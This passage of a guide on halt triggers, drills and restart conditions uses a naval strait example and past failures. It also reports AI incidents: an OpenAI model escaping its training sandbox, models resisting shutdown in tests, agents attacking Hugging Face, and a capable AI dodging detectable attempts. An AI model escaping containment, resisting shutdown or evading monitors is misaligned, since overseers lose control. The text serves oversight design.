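The trigger sheet for the strait has been signed, but nobody has yet tried to use it to stop anything. In most of the AI incidents that Perez studied, nothing stopped the system.

Stops were more common when the system was more autonomous. Perez reads this as an early sign of the problem AI agents pose. The pattern may also arise because a driverless car's failures are easy to see, while a biased risk score can do harm for years before anyone notices.

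The two language models that coded the study's incidents have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may misread an incident in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators. Deciding whether a stop was possible also requires a judgement about something that did not happen. The study counts stops of every kind, so it cannot show how often a trigger agreed in advance works.

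It can still help a drafter decide what to test first. With software that advises people, the most likely gap is in the authority to order a halt, and a call to the duty officer at three in the morning may expose it. With a vehicle or an agent, someone should first check that the stop mechanism works.

### How triggers fail, and the early signs

The space shuttle Challenger flew despite a formal rule against flying. In 1985 engineers found that hot gas had burned through a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and NASA imposed a "launch constraint", which barred further flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the rule. The manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the night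 before the seventh flight, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged this advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C). A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, six in a row would still have ended safely 78 per cent of the time, so six safe flights were weaker evidence that the seals were good enough than they may have looked. People kept repeating a waiver without new evidence, and anyone who had counted the waivers could have seen this warning sign months before the accident. In the strait, a cleared inspector already has to sign each waiver. The board adds a rule that a second waiver of the same line within a month suspends boardings until all five members have discussed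 it.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. It had no rule for when to halt, and its staff had no rehearsed way to stop, so they looked for the fault while the system kept trading. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails mentioning the error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. A reviewer could have found both the missing procedure and the unread emails before that day by asking who would stop the trading software, how long it would take and which messages that person had to read.

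The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 could have held their fire, but the British inquiry found that Patriot crews had trained to recognise threats and not to spot false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. The Army had taught its operators to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With millions of possible encounters, even a very rare error was likely to happen.

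Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the crew was keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was still set to fire automatically. The early sign of misplaced trust is a crew that never overrules the machine in exercises, often because the exercises never include a case where the machine is wrong.

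People can also trust alarms too little. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85 to 99 per cent of alarms from patient monitors needed no action. Staff turned them down, switched them off or stopped noticing them, and hospitals had reported 80 deaths linked to alarms in three and a half years. Records show this kind of fatigue well before a disaster, as officers take longer to acknowledge alarms, or acknowledge them within a second or two, too fast to have read them. The remedy is usually to reduce the number of alarms, for example by requiring a second independent sign before one sounds, because telling tired people to pay more attention rarely works for long.

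The last common failure is to move a threshold once the operation has reached it, although there are often good reasons to revise one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development. AiNews quoted a clause added in 2025 that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, once OpenAI has confirmed that the risks have changed. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

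Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a threshold was revised in good faith or to avoid a halt. A change made just after an unwelcome reading deserves more suspicion than one made on a scheduled date. Drafters can prevent much of the dispute with a rule that a new threshold applies only to later readings, so the halt still goes ahead if the old threshold has already been met.

An operation can also drift past a threshold that hasn't changed. Perez describes an AI assistant that strays from its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a stop. The board in the strait therefore compares each month's boardings with those of both the first month and the previous month.

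### OpenAI's missed halt in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was training on a search task. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run manually until about two and a half hours later.

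So detection worked and a person saw the alert quickly, but the machine did not stop and nobody stepped in. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the shutdown had worked. A drafter can guard against this by requiring the system to confirm that it has halted, and a named person to stop it manually if no confirmation arrives within a minute or two.

OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In November it announced a new way to stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps:

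1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If not, it refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission instead of checking each time. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

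Some AI models have acted against their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. Control Room meets this condition in principle, because the check happens outside the model. Because Control Room refuses by default, a fault in it causes a false halt rather than a missed one. That suits research, where losing an hour of training only costs money, but it would be a poor choice for the missile-defence battery.

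The 35 seconds cover only the last part of a halt. If Control Room had worked as described on 20 September, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the escape instead of nearly three hours, provided the person who saw the alert had decided at once. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have been spent on detection, so a faster switch would now make little difference. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. Someone judging such a system should ask how long the whole halt takes, from the first sign of trouble until the last effect has stopped.

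OpenAI offers similar monitoring to outside developers who build on its models. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitoring can block some kinds of request, but for others it can only alert the developer, and it does not cover an older kind of connection. A developer who has set up the alerts could easily believe that the system will also stop the model.

### Running drills

Drills should start simple and become more realistic. First, the people named in the trigger sit round a table while someone reads out a failure, and each says what they would do. This takes an hour and often reveals that two people each think the other will make the decision. Next, to test communications, someone sends an unannounced practice order at night and times each reply. After that, the team should actually halt part of the operation and bring it to its safe state. Netflix did something similar with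 its Chaos Monkey program, which shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to learn from what broke.

The most demanding drill is to introduce a staged failure into a working system. Airports do this by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns that the weapon was fake only after responding to it. In the strait, the inspector could tell the boarding team's safety officer about the drill, then change a ship's number on one list and see whether anyone reports the mismatch.

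Such tests matter because people are worse at finding what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. An exercise packed with failures will therefore make a duty officer look more alert than they would be on an ordinary night. Inserting occasional simulated failures into real work measures alertness more accurately.

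Some drills should contain no failure, or officers will learn that a drill always ends in a halt. Suppose the task force runs 30 drills, 15 with a failure and 15 without. If the officers halt in 13 of the drills with a failure and 1 of those without, they have missed 13 per cent of the failures and halted wrongly in 7 per cent of the sound cases. But 15 is a small sample. To be 95 per cent confident that officers miss fewer than one failure in ten, the task force would need them to halt in 29 drills with a failure in a row, because officers who missed exactly one in ten would do that less than 5 per cent of the time.

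### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a review board needs, and each can mislead:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from signal to safe state | Start when the reading first met the threshold and stop when the last part of the operation is safe | Starting the clock when someone noticed leaves out the delay in detection |
| Missed halts | The share of staged failures that nobody stopped in time, plus any real ones | People can stage only the failures they have imagined |
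| False halts | Stops ordered when nothing was wrong, in drills and in real work | None at all may mean that officers are afraid to stop |
| Listed failures covered | The share of failures on the pre-mortem's list that have a tested trigger | A team that lists only three failures can easily cover them all |
| Waivers granted | The number for each trigger, with who signed them and why | A commander can get the same result by changing the threshold |

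For the first measure, the slowest time is more useful than the average. In the strait example, there are 25 minutes to turn back a boarding team before the team goes silent. In ten invented drills, nine halts take between 9 and 18 minutes. In the tenth, the duty officer is on deck without a radio, the deputy has the wrong frequency, and the order goes out after 27 minutes. The average is 15 minutes, well within the limit, but one boarding in ten would go ahead if the teams depended on the order. In the tenth drill, the team turns back anyway because it has heard no confirmation, so the drill also shows that the rule about silence works.

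Coverage needs a similar check. The percentage of failures that have triggers should appear alongside a list of those that don't, since one of them may be the worst. A board may decide that a failure is too unlikely or too hard to detect to justify a trigger, but someone should sign that decision.

A record with few incidents is weak evidence of safety, especially with capable AI. Perez warns that a more capable system may be better at predicting which attempts people would detect and may avoid only those. Fewer incidents would then be recorded because the remaining attempts were harder to detect. This is another reason to test with staged failures, where the testers know how many failures there are to find.

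### When the testers may not know the scenario

Secrecy makes all of this harder. Under the strait's compartment line, technicians must send the words "line one" if the sensor gives three ships almost identical readings. The people who run the drills know nothing about the sensor, so they cannot stage a deception or judge whether the technicians responded well.

One solution is to split the test in two, so that only the first part involves the secret. People inside the compartment test whether the technicians send the order when they see the right readings, and people outside it test whether the order leads to a safe state. If the technicians recognise the pattern 90 per cent of the time and the duty officer acts in time on 95 per cent of the orders, the whole chain works about 86 per cent of the time, assuming the two parts fail independently.

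They may not be independent, and a split test can miss a fault at the join. Perhaps the technicians' radio is on a channel that the duty officer does not monitor at night. The 1980 hostage rescue, whose planners never rehearsed the full mission with all its units together, shows where testing only the parts can lead. So at least some drills in the strait have to run from one end to the other without telling anyone more than they may know:

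1. The sensor engineer from another command, who did not help to write the trigger, prepares a recording of false readings and seals a note of what should happen.
2. The inspector chooses a night at random and has the recording played into the technicians' display.
3. If the technicians send "line one", the duty officer suspends night boardings as if the order were real. The unbriefed testers time everything from that moment.
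4. The inspector compares the result with the sealed note. The unbriefed board members learn whether the drill succeeded and how long the open part took.

The engineer writes the recording because people who test their own trigger tend to stage exactly the failure they had in mind. There may be nobody else to ask in a compartment of a few people, and the board should then treat the test result with more caution.

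Drills of this kind can also protect the secret. If the inspector runs one a month and a real deception occurs about once every two years, there will be 24 drills for each real suspension. A smuggler who sees the boardings stop for a night and concludes that the sensor has failed would have only a 4 per cent chance of being right. The drills take up 12 nights of boardings a year, compared with about 73 if the task force cancelled one night in five at random. However, they hide only short halts, and a duty officer who knows the odds may begin to treat "line one" as a drill. The officer must therefore respond to every order in the same way, and the inspector watches for slower responses.

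Outsiders can also test a trigger through its response to effects alone. A team that knows only the public trigger sheet could try to cause a wrongful boarding by any means, such as a borrowed boat with a false transponder signal. If the count of fruitless searches halts the operation, the trigger has worked, and nobody needs to know why the boat received a high score. Responding to effects alone can also work in a real emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own AI agents four days later.

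### Conditions for restarting

Drafters should write down the conditions for restarting an operation beforehand, for the same reason they write down the trigger for halting it. A commander with a shipment approaching will find many reasons to think that the fault has gone.

The first condition is that someone has preserved the evidence. Repairs often destroy it, for instance when an engineer restarts a server and wipes its memory. Before any repairs, the task force copies the logs, the version of the model, the data it received and the lists it produced. The inspector keeps a second copy with its fingerprint, and keeps any sensor data inside the compartment. If lives are at risk and repairs can't wait for the copying, the officer who goes ahead records what was lost.

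The next condition is that the investigators have found the cause. A period without trouble is a poor substitute for finding it. Suppose the system swapped two tracks about once in every 50 boardings. If nobody fixed the fault, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that the next 50 boardings all went well. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take 149 boardings without a swap, or almost two weeks at the permitted limit, with real crews taking the risk. Reproducing the failure is quicker and safer. The engineers feed the data from the night of the failure to the old software and check that it swaps the same two tracks. They then feed the same data to the repaired software, along with other cases in which ships passed close together.

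If the rules forbade a restart whenever nobody could find the cause, one unexplained fault would end an important operation for good, and officers who knew that would be slower to halt. The board can instead allow a restart if the task force removes the suspect part or adds a check that would catch the failure before it did harm. If the fault was swapped tracks, for example, sailors could confirm every ship's identity by sight until the engineers found the cause.

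OpenAI set two conditions for ending its September pause. The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). These are fairly good conditions because someone with access could check both. The company's public statement was looser, because it relied on the company's own confidence, which is hard to check from outside. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

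Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. These changes to the arrangement that failed go further than closing a single gap. OpenAI also decided not to resume the run that had escaped and planned to train a new model instead, a sensible precaution if the old one had learned to look for ways out.

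OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. Under its 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The staged return of Claude Fable 5 in June shows that government researchers could test a company's repairs in about two weeks, which counts against the possible defence that nobody outside understood the systems well enough to decide within days. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the company had to show this documentation to an outside reviewer, the reviewer could use it to decide whether a restart was justified.

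A restart can also happen in stages. In August, after an earlier two-week pause, OpenAI kept many jobs on hold until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how its largest planned run stayed on hold while it trained smaller models to test its safeguards. In the strait, boardings resume in daylight, with no more than three a day. Night boardings resume after a week if every ship has matched its number or photograph.

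Who decides on a restart depends on how easily others can check the condition. When a missing search report arrives, the software can release the next list by itself. After tracks have been swapped, the commander proposes a restart, an engineer who does not report to the commander certifies the repair, and the board must agree. The commander objects that the board could end the operation by not answering. The board therefore has 48 hours to agree or give its reasons for not agreeing, after which the inspector decides.

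After a halt under the compartment line, the two briefed members and their sensor engineer judge whether the sensor is reliable again. They tell the others only whether the task force has met the restart conditions. If every drill ended after one night, a longer halt could reveal the secret, since a real deception might take a week to sort out. The inspector therefore makes a few drills last several nights, although this means the commander gives up more boardings.

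Finally, the people who need to know should hear about both the halt and the restart, including everyone who received the order to stop. A boarding team that misses the restart may stay in port, and one that misunderstands it may go back to an old list. Anyone who holds a faulty list or report must be told that it is unreliable. The board receives an account of the cause, with the secret parts in a separate note for its briefed members. The supplier is told if its model was at fault, and a fishing crew boarded by mistake should get an apology and a way to claim for damage.

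Wider disclosure can help others who use the same technology. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, together with six reports from the previous six months. The procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI chooses what to report. A military force will disclose much less, but it could share a sanitised description of the fault with other units that run the same software.

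### A checklist for judging a trigger regime

A reviewer with limited time could ask these questions and request a document or a drill result in support of each answer:

1. Does each trigger state what to observe, the threshold, the time window, the source of the reading, the action and the person who must act?
2. Would the reading still be right if the feared failure had begun?
3. Can that person halt the operation without asking someone who wants it to continue?
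4. What was the slowest time from signal to safe state in recent drills, and how much time is there before the harm?
5. When did someone last halt the working system, and how did they confirm that it had stopped?
6. What happens if the radio, the duty officer or the halt mechanism itself fails?
7. How many false halts have there been, and what happened to the people who ordered them?
8. Which failures on the list have no tested trigger, and who accepted that?
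9. How many waivers has each trigger had, and who outside the operation saw them?
10. Who can change a threshold, and could the change excuse a reading already taken?
11. If part of a trigger is secret, who outside the chain of command has read it and seen it tested?
12. What must the operators show before restarting, who decides, and who keeps the evidence?
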